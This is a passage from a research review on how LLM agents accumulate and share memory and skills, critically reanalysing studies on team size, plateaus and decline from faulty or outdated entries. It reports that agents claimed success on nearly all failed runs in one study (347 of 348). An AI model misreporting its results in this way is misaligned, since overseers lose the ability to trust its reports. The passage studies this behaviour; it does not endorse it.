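In the studies discussed so far, the contributing agents worked on separate tasks. In *EMR* (2026), several agents reason about the same medical questions. The system's accuracy and its store of experience both grew with the number of agents, and the gains in accuracy then flattened. The store may not have caused the rise in accuracy, because a larger team also brings more views and discussion to each question, with or without a store.

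*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined team size and accumulated experience together. Its memory system, LLMA-Mem, records each task, periodically turns successful records into general procedures, and tracks what each agent is good at. Teams of one, three, five and seven agents worked through 16 research tasks in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each team's final output (the task score), communication and planning.

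| Backbone | Task score, 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens per task, 7 agents relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.08 | 76.89 | 77.33 | 78.22 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 72.44 | 73.75 | 73.33 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 60.95 | 57.95 | 63.33 | 75.71 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 72.86 | 70.00 | 71.67 | 5.0 times |

Only Qwen3-next-80B produced much better output in a team of seven than alone, but a team of three using that model did worse than one agent. With Qwen3-32B, the teams of five and seven both scored below the single agent. The other two models gained little more than one point while using over six times as many tokens.

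Wu and colleagues judge growth by a different measure, which combines the task and communication scores. They compute the average score so far after each task, then average those averages. By this measure, seven agents beat one by 4 to 19 points with every model. But larger teams sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Claude's team of five overtook its team of seven after about the fifth task and finished slightly ahead, and Qwen3-32B's team of three beat its team of five. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a smaller team can do better in the long run if it makes better use of its experience.

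This measure is poorly suited to detecting learning, though. The first task counts in all 16 running averages and the last in only one, so they carry 21% and 0.4% of the total weight. The first three tasks together carry 48%, and in this experiment LLMA-Mem didn't write its first general procedures until after the third. A high value therefore mostly reflects good performance on the early tasks. The communication half may also put a single agent at a disadvantage, since it has no one to communicate with.

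Subtracting this early-weighted figure from the plain average of the same scores gives a rough estimate of improvement over time, because the difference is larger when later tasks go better than earlier ones. The difference was 5 to 16 points for single agents and 2 to 5 points for teams of seven, and it was larger for the single agent with all four models. So the teams of seven seem to have started higher and improved less. This inference holds only if both figures treat failed runs the same way, and 16 tasks is a small sample.

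It is also unclear how much of the team-size effect involved the memory store. Wu and colleagues did not test teams of different sizes without memory, and they don't specify whether the agents shared a store or each had their own. In a separate test on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, the same team scored 49.7 with private stores, 46.8 with a shared store and 49.2 without memory. Wu and colleagues attribute the shared store's lower score to the division of roles. A debugging agent may retrieve an entry from a planning agent, and advice suited to one role can mislead an agent in the other.

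### Shared and isolated lines of evolution

Pooling has a clearer advantage in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), where agents improve by rewriting their own code. They change the tools and workflow around the language model, not its weights. In each iteration, the system selects two parent agents from an archive, ranking candidates by performance × √novelty. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents that solve the most similar set of tasks. For each parent, the system collects past code changes, an attempt at an unsolved task, the log of that attempt and the result. Each parent receives the material from both and uses it to change its own code. Each resulting agent joins the archive if it still works.

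Weng and colleagues compared this shared method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which each new agent descends from a single parent and learns only from that parent's records. On SWE-bench Verified, they ran the shared method for 30 iterations with two new agents each and the isolated method for 60 iterations with one, so that each produced 60 agents. Both methods used the same schedule of models, and each cost about $13,000 to run. The shared method scored 71.0% and the isolated one 56.7%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%, with 40 agents and about $1,500 per method.

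An analysis of the agents' code suggests that sharing helped by letting agents combine discoveries that a single line of descent would have had to make on its own. Weng and colleagues identified nine important additions to the agents' tools. The best agent from the shared method had eight of them, while the best from the isolated method had five. The isolated agents had discovered the other four too, but in branches that did not lead to the best agent. The best shared agent also had 17 distinct ancestors, compared with 9 for the best isolated agent, partly because each new agent in the shared method learns from two parents.

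The size of the advantage is less certain, because the two methods may have been tested on different sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A single run on all 500 tasks can't produce a score of 56.7%, since 283 successes make 56.6% and 284 make 56.8%. That score matches 34 out of 60, and the two preliminary stages of testing had 60 tasks in total. The other score, 71.0%, is exactly 355 out of 500 and isn't possible on 60 tasks. The mismatch could also arise if the figures are averages. The Polyglot scores match 53 and 41 out of 60, and those 60 tasks would include the ten used to guide the agents' evolution.

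The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of access to other agents' experience, because each agent in the shared method reads two sets of records before it revises its code and so has twice as much evidence for each revision. The methods had similar bills, but that doesn't establish equal token use, which is the basis for comparison in some studies of solo populations. Every group had two agents, so the experiment doesn't show what a third or tenth contributor would add.

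### Sharing between users

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, kept the total experience the same and varied which parts each agent could read. In their system, ShareMem, each user's agent has a private store and can also read a pool of procedures shared by all the agents. Personal preferences stay private. They compared this agent with the same agent limited to its private store. Both versions read at most five entries per task, so the sharing agent doesn't benefit from reading more.

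Hu and colleagues' most informative test used Mind2Web, which scores an agent's choices on recorded pages from real websites. They divided 1,009 human demonstrations among 20 simulated users so that each user was tested on websites for which only other users had demonstrations. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the agent chose the right page element and action in 36.9% of steps without memory, 43.1% with a private store and 47.2% with sharing. Across four models, sharing scored 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher than a private store.

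They then redistributed the same demonstrations among the same 20 users, again using the Qwen model. When users' own stores covered the relevant website for about half of the test tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When the stores covered it for 99% of tasks, sharing made no difference (−0.1 points), so agents did as well with their own user's demonstrations, about 50 on average, as with all 1,009. Demonstrations from the other 19 users helped when they covered a website missing from the user's own store, but had no measurable benefit once that store included some from the same website.

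The gain from sharing also depended on who produced the experience. It shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3 when Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including unsuccessful actions. This is a bad sign for compounding, which depends on agents' own attempts.

Another version of the test started with empty stores and added agents' attempts as they worked through the tasks. When only attempts with at least 90% of the steps correct were added, sharing agents scored 39.0%, agents with private stores 36.2%, and agents without memory about 37%. The sharing agents also produced 43 admissible attempts per run, against 27 for agents with private stores. This is an early sign that shared experience can help agents produce more experience worth sharing, which compounding requires. However, Hu and colleagues did not test the enlarged stores on fresh agents, and the sharing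 agents' final score was only about two points above the no-memory baseline.

Sharing helped less on two other benchmarks. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents handle deliveries, travel and similar services for 56 users, it raised average success by between 1.3 and 2.5 points. On MemoryCode, which tests coding to each user's requirements, it added between 0.2 and 2.9 points. A separate MemoryCode experiment shows a gain of 9.5 points, but Hu and colleagues caution that this measures private and shared experience together. In their main results for the same model, sharing accounted for 2.9 of those points.

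More contributors can also add material that doesn't apply to the agent reading it. One user's naming convention can be wrong for another user, although a procedure for writing a function may suit everyone. Hu and colleagues tested a version that let agents see other users' preferences, labelled by source and marked as less authoritative than the current user's own. On MemoryCode, this version scored lower than the private store with three of the four models.

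Agents often use each other's entries when they can. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), groups of three agents built a shared library of skills over 30 days, and 62% to 65% of their skill calls used a skill that another agent had written. If all three had contributed equally and chosen skills without regard to authorship, the figure would have been 67%. Other agents' skills raised errors about as often as an agent's own. The library grew almost linearly, from 48 skills on day 10 to 90 on day 20 and 133 on day 30. These figures show that skills written by one agent run properly for another, but they don't establish that the agents performed better.

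All of these measurements come from benchmarks, simulated environments or simulated users. *SkillClaw* (2026) is designed for people who each run their own agent and share skills that improve over successive rounds, but none of the results above shows what happens in everyday use as more people join a service. The Mind2Web experiment suggests that the benefit in everyday use would depend on how much of each new task a user's own history already covers, which researchers choose when they set up a benchmark.

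## Evidence that gains level off

The ALFWorld agent built by Sarukkai and colleagues made most of its progress in its first 100 tasks and little in the next 3,400. This pattern suggests that an agent in an unfamiliar environment lacks only a few facts and habits, that a small store of experience supplies them, and that further experience adds little.

Gains could level off for three reasons. If most tasks belong to a few common types, the store soon holds a useful entry for each, and new entries help only with rare tasks. Agents may also keep writing the same lessons, so the store gets longer but still lacks useful advice. Or the store may contain the right advice, but the backbone model can't act on it.

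Each explanation predicts a different result. If the store already covers the common types of task, new types should restart the growth. If entries repeat each other, deleting the duplicates should barely affect performance. If the backbone is the limit, better entries won't help, but a stronger model reading the same store will. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing whether the backbone is the limit. In their experiment with a pooled store, GPT-OSS 20B failed most of the ALFWorld tasks even when the store contained the solutions. The search method may have caused some of those failures, since the agent read one short segment at a time.

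### Libraries that grow without adding much

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests single agents on long streams of related tasks. It has five domains (healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work) with 100 tasks each. The tasks go from easy to hard, and the early ones give practice in skills that later ones need. The finance stream, for example, starts with finding a cash balance in a table and later requires a program that calculates a company's cost of capital. After each task, the agent sees the grader's feedback and can write or revise its own skills. The baseline is the same agent with its history and skills wiped before every task.

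Keeping the experience raised the average score from about 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain improved. These figures are averages over whole streams, so they don't show when the gains occurred. A plot of scores over time would be hard to interpret, because the tasks get harder as the library grows. It would be more useful to plot the gap between scores with and without the kept experience at each point in the stream.

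Skills contributed little on average. Guan and colleagues tested a version of the agent that kept earlier tasks and feedback but could not write skills. Across two models and three domains, the average score was 0.469 for the agent that started afresh each time, 0.585 with retained context and feedback, and 0.582 with skills added. These averages count only tasks where every version produced a valid output. Skills tended to help when the answer had to match exactly, but the version without them usually did better on open-ended questions.

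On healthcare questions with a single exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%, with or without a skill library. A jump that large may mean the agent had learned what form of answer the grader accepts. It would need only a few tasks to learn this and could gain from it only once, so its score would rise early and then level off.

As a rough check on coverage, Guan and colleagues also had a model label the core skills that each task in the benchmark requires. On average, earlier tasks had exercised only 35.5% of the skills a new task needed, so the streams had not run out of new material. Healthcare had the lowest share of recurring skills (23.2%) but the largest average gain (0.149), while office work had the highest share (46.2%) and a gain of only 0.054. Five domains are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reusing skills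 drove the improvement.

The clearest sign of repetition is that GPT-4o wrote 384 skills over the 500 tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. In mathematics, GPT-4o wrote 97 skills from 100 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex used its skills in later tasks more often than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4.1-mini rated their quality higher on average (7.9 against 5.7). Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, the weaker model, tends to save fragments of particular tasks instead of merging them into general procedures.

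The larger library also came with a smaller improvement. GPT-4o gained 0.077, while GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.098. Because GPT-4o started much lower, it closed only about 10% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 22% for GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the models differ in far more than their libraries, and GPT-4o might have gained less from any set of skills. It was also not part of the test without skills, so the results don't show whether its 384 entries contributed anything.

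In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) notes that skill names and descriptions in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if it never opens the skill. Zhang also treats changing a library's size and contents as a separate comparison from switching skills on or off. Skills that each help when tested alone may therefore help less, or do harm, when an agent has to choose among all of them.

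### A pooled library, night by night

*SkillClaw* tested pooled experience by simulating eight users for six days. Each user had a separate agent running on Qwen3-Max, and all the agents shared one library of skills. During the day the agents worked on tasks from WildClawBench, a set of 60 practical computer tasks, and the system recorded every tool call, error and reply.

At night, the system grouped the sessions by the skills they had used, so if a skill worked for one user and failed for another, the two sessions appeared together. A separate agent read each group and could refine the skill, write a new one or leave the library unchanged. The system then ran the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compared the results. If the new version did better, all eight users' agents received it the next morning.

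The reported scores, in per cent, cover four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 | 60.34 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 34.55 | 34.55 | 34.55 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 | 21.80 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
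| Average | 28.08 | 34.04 | 34.04 | 35.17 | 37.17 | 37.17 |

Two thirds of the average gain came after the first night. Both later rises followed nights on which the library did not change. The system had retested the existing skills, got a higher result and carried it forward, so these rises are less informative than they look. The safety library's later score may partly reflect revisions accepted on the second and third nights, but the search library had accepted nothing since the first. *SkillClaw* attributes the search gains to a series of improvements leading to better planning, but the planning skill was not proposed until the fifth night, and the system rejected it.

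These retests also show how noisy the scores are. The same search library scored 30.00% and then 34.55%, and the same safety library scored 24.00% and then 32.00%. The first-night gains in the other categories and in search ranged from 6.3 to 10.2 points, not much larger than these differences, so even the early jump is uncertain.

*SkillClaw* claims that the library in use does not degrade, because the system deploys only updates that pass the nightly test. The table's scores can't confirm this, because each is the best so far and so cannot fall. Checking the claim would require rerunning every task each day with the current library and reporting the score even when it falls. The nightly test covers only a selection of the day's tasks, so an update could pass and still make the agents worse at other tasks.

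Repetition seems to partly explain why gains levelled off after the first night. The system considered new or revised skills on 15 occasions, counting each category on each night separately, and rejected them on 13. In the search category, the skill accepted on the first night told agents to check that a file exists before reading it. Three of the four later proposals expanded on the same problem. But the users also kept drawing on the same small benchmark, so its common difficulties may have run out. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Because every run had eight users, it also can't show whether one user's library would have levelled off sooner or at a lower score.

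### Similar tasks and the order they arrive in

If coverage explains the early gains, they should be larger where tasks resemble one another. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this with single agents that each kept their own memory. Its method, ReMem, lets an agent discard unhelpful entries as it works. ReMem's gain over a simpler baseline correlated with the similarity of the tasks in a dataset, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, success rose from 50% to 92% on ALFWorld's repetitive chores but fell from 23% to 13% on the AIME25 mathematics problems, a difference of only three questions.

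With about ten datasets, a correlation of 0.56 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether a task requires many steps in an environment (ALFWorld) or a single answer (AIME25). The correlation also concerns only the size of the gain. Wei and colleagues did not test the coverage explanation's prediction that stores for similar tasks will level off sooner.

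Wei and colleagues tested whether the order of tasks matters. An agent that only retrieved similar past attempts averaged 57% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld when easy tasks came first and 69% when hard tasks came first. For ReMem, the figures were 77% and 81%. The researchers suggest that experience from hard tasks transfers better. Alternatively, memory may help most on easier tasks, which an agent attempts with a full memory only when they come last.

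The order of tasks can create or hide a plateau. Wei and colleagues label their plots of cumulative success over interactive tasks "not learning curves".

Difficulty also matters in *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but part of its effect may come from how the tasks were sorted. Wang and colleagues tested an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 with groups of questions that shared background material, and sorted the groups into easy, medium and hard by the agent's score without memory. On the easy groups, the agent scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with any of 13 memory methods. On the hard groups, it scored 0.0% without memory and up to 13.0% with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps most on difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones.

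Sorting by the baseline's own score can produce this pattern even if memory has no effect. Some groups will land in the hard set because the agent was unlucky, and others in the easy set because it was lucky. If the sorting and the comparison used the same baseline results, as seems likely from the 0.0%, scores would tend to rise on the hard set and fall on the easy set in any second run. Averaging the three levels removes most of this distortion. On that average, the baseline scores 21.6% and the memory methods score between 20.0% and 24.8%, so memory made little difference overall in this test.

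### A law in which the scarcest resource sets the limit

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, which supplied the coverage formula described earlier, proposes a general explanation for plateaus. It offers the following scaling law as a hypothesis:

excess error ≈ max over j of aⱼ · xⱼ^(−αⱼ)

Excess error is the error above a floor that memory cannot lower and that depends on the model and the tasks. Each xⱼ is the amount of one resource relative to a reference level. The resources are relevant experience, storage capacity, the amount an agent can read for each task, and the computation used to write and maintain entries. The constants aⱼ and αⱼ determine how much error a shortage causes and how fast that error shrinks as the resource grows. Only the largest term counts, so adding more of the scarcest resource improves performance only until another becomes the scarcest.

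Suppose, with invented numbers, that limited experience causes 40% excess error, limited storage causes 20%, and both exponents are 0.5. Quadrupling experience halves the first term to 20%. After that, more experience doesn't help because storage is now the limit. Quadrupling storage would lower its term to 10%, and more experience would then help until it reached 16 times its original level. Gains in this example do level off at 20%, but only with the original amount of storage.

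The three causes from the start of this section affect different parts of the law. A weak backbone raises the floor. Repeated entries take up storage and reading space without adding relevant experience. The coverage formula gives one way to derive the storage term. The exponent in that derivation depends on how unevenly tasks require different pieces of knowledge.

The evidence for the law is thin. Its illustrative curves are synthetic, and no one has measured its exponents. In one test on questions about stored conversations, letting the model read four times as much raised the score by 3.8 points with the full history but only 0.9 with one eighth of it. This fits the idea that extra reading helps little when there is little to read. But in another test, the effect of memory fell from +7.1 points after 64 training dialogues to −13.9 after 256, while the store was less than half full. The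 formula can't produce that decline. The law could still hold if it describes the best result any method could achieve rather than what a particular method achieves, but that interpretation also makes it difficult to refute.

### Telling a plateau from a ceiling or a short run

A curve can also flatten because scores are already near the benchmark's maximum. In *EvoMemBench*, the agent completed 93.5% of one type of ALFWorld chore without memory. Three retrieval methods each reached 97.8%, or 45 of 46 tasks, which left only one task to improve on. On chores that involve moving two objects, the same agent completed 57.8% without memory and 84.4% with the best method, so the test could still measure further gains. In a small side test in *SkillClaw*, the score on saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% after one round of updates, so a second round could not have improved it.

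Other runs may be too short to show whether gains level off. *SkillClaw* had only five nights of updates. In the *EvoMemBench* test of easy and hard questions, each group averaged about seven questions and the store was emptied between groups, so the agents could accumulate little. *ContinualSkillBench* is longer, with 100 tasks, but that is about where the ALFWorld agent's growth changed from fast to slow.

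Slow growth is also very hard to detect. If the ALFWorld agent kept improving at its later pace, doubling its experience again would add about one point. Measuring a rise from 89% to 90% with a standard error of half a point would take about 7,800 independent test attempts at each store size, nearly 60 times the number of tasks in ALFWorld's standard test set.

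## Evidence that mistaken and outdated entries cause decline, and whether filtering prevents it

A store can contain entries that were wrong from the start, and entries that were right when an agent saved them but no longer apply. Both can lower performance as the store grows, because agents tend to imitate what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this tendency experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. The same tendency makes good entries useful, so whether a growing store improves performance depends largely on whether the system can keep bad entries out.

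Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, each working alone with its own store of past tasks and outputs. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks). AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds (2,000 tasks). The third agent assigns network traffic to one of 34 categories, most of them types of attack (1,200 tasks). The last two agents give a single answer to each task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

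### How a mistake spreads

Suppose the driving agent plans a path that drifts out of its lane, and the system stores that path. On a later task with a similar road, the search returns the path and the agent copies the drift. The system stores the second path too, so on the next similar task the search can find two bad examples. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far the damage could go. An agent reads one entry per task. It fails 30% of the time after reading a correct entry and 80% of the time after reading a wrong one. The store starts with correct entries, so the agent succeeds on 70% of its first tasks. If the system stores every attempt, wrong entries become more common and more attempts fail, until the failure rate q settles where

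q = 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q

This gives q = 60%, so success falls from 70% to 40%. It doesn't fall further because the agent sometimes succeeds despite a bad example. Success stays at 70% if a judge keeps out every failure, and settles at about 56% if the judge keeps out only half. The model leaves out the benefit of having more entries to choose from, which may outweigh the harm.

Xiong and colleagues measured the harm directly by repeating the driving tasks with the same retrieved entries but replacing each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately. When the store accepted everything or relied on a weak judge, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. When it accepted only paths close to the correct ones, the gap gradually closed, and by the end the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones. Only the stored outputs differed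 between the versions, so this is good evidence that wrong entries caused the decline.

The similarity measurements are less conclusive. For each agent, the average similarity of tasks and the average similarity of outputs rose together over a run. But similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so outputs would resemble the stored ones to some extent even without imitation. The appendix also describes the driving agent's output similarity as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than imitation.

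A correct entry can also mislead. Suppose a stored program correctly counts the prescriptions for one drug, and a clinician then asks how many patients received another. The two questions have nearly the same wording, so the search returns the program. If the agent changes only the drug's name, it counts a patient with three prescriptions three times. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for entries that look relevant but don't suit the new task. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that such entries mainly left the agent to rely on its own reasoning. In the 2026 conference version, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), they go further and write that seemingly correct attempts can be misleading as examples.

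### Storing everything or only what passes

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies that started from the same small store. The first added nothing to it, and the second added every attempt. The third added attempts that a weak judge approved. For driving and network traffic, the judge was a language model that read the attempt, while EHRAgent's attempts passed if the agent itself declared the task finished. In the fourth, a program stood in for a careful human reviewer and added an attempt if its output matched the correct answer or, for driving, came close enough.

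The table gives success over the whole run, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Weak judge | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict judge | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

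The agents for hospital records and driving, two of the three tested, did worse when everything was added to memory than when nothing was. If the attempts were independent, the standard errors on those differences would be about 1.0 point for hospital records and 1.5 for driving, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Over time, performance stayed flat or fell when everything was added, but kept rising under the strict judge. For network traffic, the policies differed by at most 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2. Xiong and colleagues did not test the agents without memory, so an agent that declined may still have done better than it would have with none.

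In driving, the weak and strict judges produced stores of almost the same length but different quality, and success differed by 13.9 points. The weak judge also led to worse results than adding nothing, so filtering did not prevent decline in that case.

The size of each store gives a minimum for how many errors the weak judge let through. EHRAgent succeeded on about 750 tasks but stored 1,781 new attempts, so at least 58% of the additions were wrong. By the same calculation, the minimum was 24% for driving and 26% for network traffic. EHRAgent's store was the worst of the three by this measure, yet its success rate was nearly twice as high as with the original 100 entries, so the share of wrong entries doesn't by itself determine whether a store helps. This may be because a program that gives the wrong answer can still show how to find the right table, while a bad driving path contains little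 else that is useful.

The 2025 version reports that combining selective addition with deletion gives an average gain of 10 percentage points over adding everything to the store. The gain varied widely by judge and task. With the strict judge, it was 29.8 points on hospital records, 17.3 on driving and 3.5 on network traffic, for an average of 16.9. With the weak judge, the average gain was 4.5 points, and the network agent did 6.2 points worse than when everything was added. The 10-point figure no longer appears in the abstract of the 2026 version.

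### Deleting entries after they enter the store

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting entries. The first deletes entries that agents have rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The second applies once an agent has retrieved an entry about five times, and deletes the entry if the agent's average result when using it is below a threshold. For EHRAgent with the strict judge, the threshold is a success rate of 70%. The table shows how each rule changed success, in percentage points, compared with the same judge and no deletion.

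| Judge | Entries deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rarely used | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Weak | Poor results | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Weak | Both kinds | −1.8 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Strict | Rarely used | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Strict | Poor results | +3.8 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| Strict | Both kinds | +4.0 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

Deleting rarely used entries made the stores 60% to 85% smaller and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, so most of the saved entries contributed very little. Deleting entries with poor results helped all three agents when the strict judge scored the results, but hurt two of them when the weak judge did. A poor judge can do harm both by admitting bad entries and by removing good ones.

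Xiong and colleagues think the strict rule worked because it removed misaligned entries. They show that the deleted entries had led to outputs unlike the stored ones, even when the tasks looked similar. But this pattern could arise even if their explanation is wrong. The rule deletes entries that came before failures, and because the strict judge admits only correct outputs, a failed attempt will usually differ from the stored output it was supposed to follow.

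The rule also counts every failure that follows an entry's use against that entry. An entry that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will score poorly even if it helps, and because EHRAgent reads four entries at a time, each failure counts against all four. Kim and colleagues' rerankers avoid the problem with hard tasks because their training labels compare attempts with and without the entry, but this requires extra attempts. In the 2026 version, Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels, which is accurate as long as someone is already checking those results.

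After a bad entry is deleted, the attempts it influenced stay in the store. As Wang, Panaganti and Zhou point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a model that writes new lessons from those attempts can reproduce the original error.

Two further tests made the conditions harder but kept the strict judge. In the first, Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group after another. Performance stayed close to its level with mixed tasks, and the driving agent with strict addition alone did better than the comparison run. On hospital records, deleting both rarely used entries and those with poor results worked better than deleting only those with poor results. In the second test, they capped EHRAgent's store at its original size of 100 entries, so each new entry had to replace an old one. The agent still clearly outperformed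 the version with a fixed store. These tests suggest that a small, well-chosen store can keep up with a changing mix of tasks, although the correct answer to each task stayed the same throughout.

### When a correct procedure goes out of date

A filter can check an entry when it enters the store, but the right procedure may change afterwards. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this case with six models and three small simulated services (a calendar, a task list and a mail client). Each service has two versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the agent must list a calendar event's participants under "attendees" or "guests".

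A single agent first completes a task in one version. Xu and colleagues discard and repeat any attempt that gives a wrong result, so every experience is correct, as it would be with a perfect filter. The agent then receives a similar task in either the same version or the other one, while a comparison group attempts this second task with no earlier experience. The agent gets no warning if the version has changed. If it uses the old field name, the service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and saves an event with no participants. The agent can look up the current documentation with one search and read back what the service saved.

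The main experiments use five changes: a renamed field, a different way of giving an event's length, new labels for priority levels, a reversed priority scale and a different numbering of weekdays. Averaged over these changes, agents completed about 95% of tasks without experience, all of them with up-to-date experience and 46% with outdated experience. Three of the changes were visible in the tool description that the agent received with the task, but agents with outdated experience still completed only 49% of the tasks involving those changes.

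In a separate test with four changes, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. Current experience helped far more here, raising success from 63% to 100%. Once the changes made that experience outdated, it lowered success from 63% to 23%.

With experience of either kind, the agents mostly stopped checking the documentation first, searching it before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Whether they recovered depended on reading back the result. In the tests with visible changes or changed number meanings, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old format and then read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that didn't read it back. This habit explains much of the variation between models. Qwen3.8-Flash always read back its results and completed every task after outdated experience,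 while MiniMax-M3 never read them back and completed 5%.

Agents also checked their results more often when their history included a check. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier attempt with one they had written, in which the agent reads back the saved result before finishing. Success after outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%, and agents read back their results in 84% of runs, up from 30%. When the researchers removed the checking step from the written history, success was 58%. Experience-following can therefore protect an agent if the stored procedure includes a test of its result. The comparison also suggests that studies with hand-written memories may underestimate the harm from outdated ones.

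Agents succeeded less often as they were given more outdated experience, even though every item was correct when the agent acquired it. With one, three and ten earlier tasks in the conversation, success was 46%, 33% and 26%, while agents with current experience stayed at 97% or above. However, the ten tasks were all of the same kind, and the agent saw all of them at once, whereas a store would usually return only a few.

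Removing an outdated entry doesn't always help, because part of it may still be right. In another set of tasks, agents needed information from an earlier task, such as the names of a review panel. Without the earlier task, they succeeded in 3% to 10% of cases. With outdated experience, they succeeded in 47% when the earlier task was in the conversation, 61% with a saved skill, 72% with a file of notes and 76% with retrieved notes. The agents usually remembered the right people but used the wrong format, so deleting the entry would have removed the correct names along with the wrong format.

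Simple warnings, in the form of an update notice and a new version number, raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the task message to read the documentation raised it to 99%, but when the documentation didn't explain the value's meaning, success was 25%, almost the same as without the instruction. An instruction to check the saved result raised success in both cases, to 91% and 69%, but agents then made more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was current.

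Deletion based on results could eventually remove an outdated entry, but this would take a long time if the entry had a good record. Suppose an entry has led to 20 successes, and every use fails after a change. With EHRAgent's threshold of 70%, the system would delete the entry after nine failures, when its success rate fell to 20 out of 29. With the network agent's threshold of 50%, the system would still keep the entry after 20 failures. Giving more weight to recent results would shorten the delay, but only if the system detected the failures. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. A system that relied on such reports, as EHRAgent's weak judge does, would store nearly all of those failures as new entries.

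### Separating the size of a store from its quality

As unsupervised stores grow, the share of faulty entries usually rises too, so it is hard to tell whether the size or the faults do the harm. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) tried to separate the two effects using libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. They started with 229 human-curated skills and added duplicates and deliberately damaged copies. The damage included references to old software versions, missing files and missing ways to check the result. In one condition, the share of damaged skills reportedly rises from 15% to 90% as the library grows, while in the other it stays at 50%.

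The agents planned ALFWorld chores without carrying them out, and a plan counted as correct only if its steps matched the reference plan exactly. Each score is a percentage averaged over three libraries with 185 tasks each.

| Method | Rising share: 200 skills | 2,000 skills | Constant share: 200 skills | 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by keywords and similarity | 43.4 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 35.9 |
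| Search along dependencies between skills | 44.1 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| Language model ranks the skills | 51.0 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| Agent repairs skills during a task | 41.6 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| SkillOps | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that size alone isn't harmful. When the damaged share stayed constant, every method except the keyword search scored higher with the larger library. The keyword search lost about seven points in both conditions, which suggests that having more similar candidates made it less accurate, whatever their quality. Most of the other changes are small. With 555 attempts per score, the standard error on a difference is about 3 points if the attempts are independent. Among the four comparison methods, only the keyword search's losses and the dependency search's gain of 6.3 points are about twice that.

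A more serious problem is that Song and colleagues describe the libraries inconsistently. A full set of results labelled as the rising-share condition repeats the constant-share scores. Their breakdown of the libraries fits neither condition, since it lists no damaged skills at size 200, 8.4% at 250 and 50% at every size from 500 upwards. It is therefore unclear which libraries produced which scores, so the experiment can't establish how size and quality each contribute. The driving agent's two stores of equal size are better evidence that quality matters.

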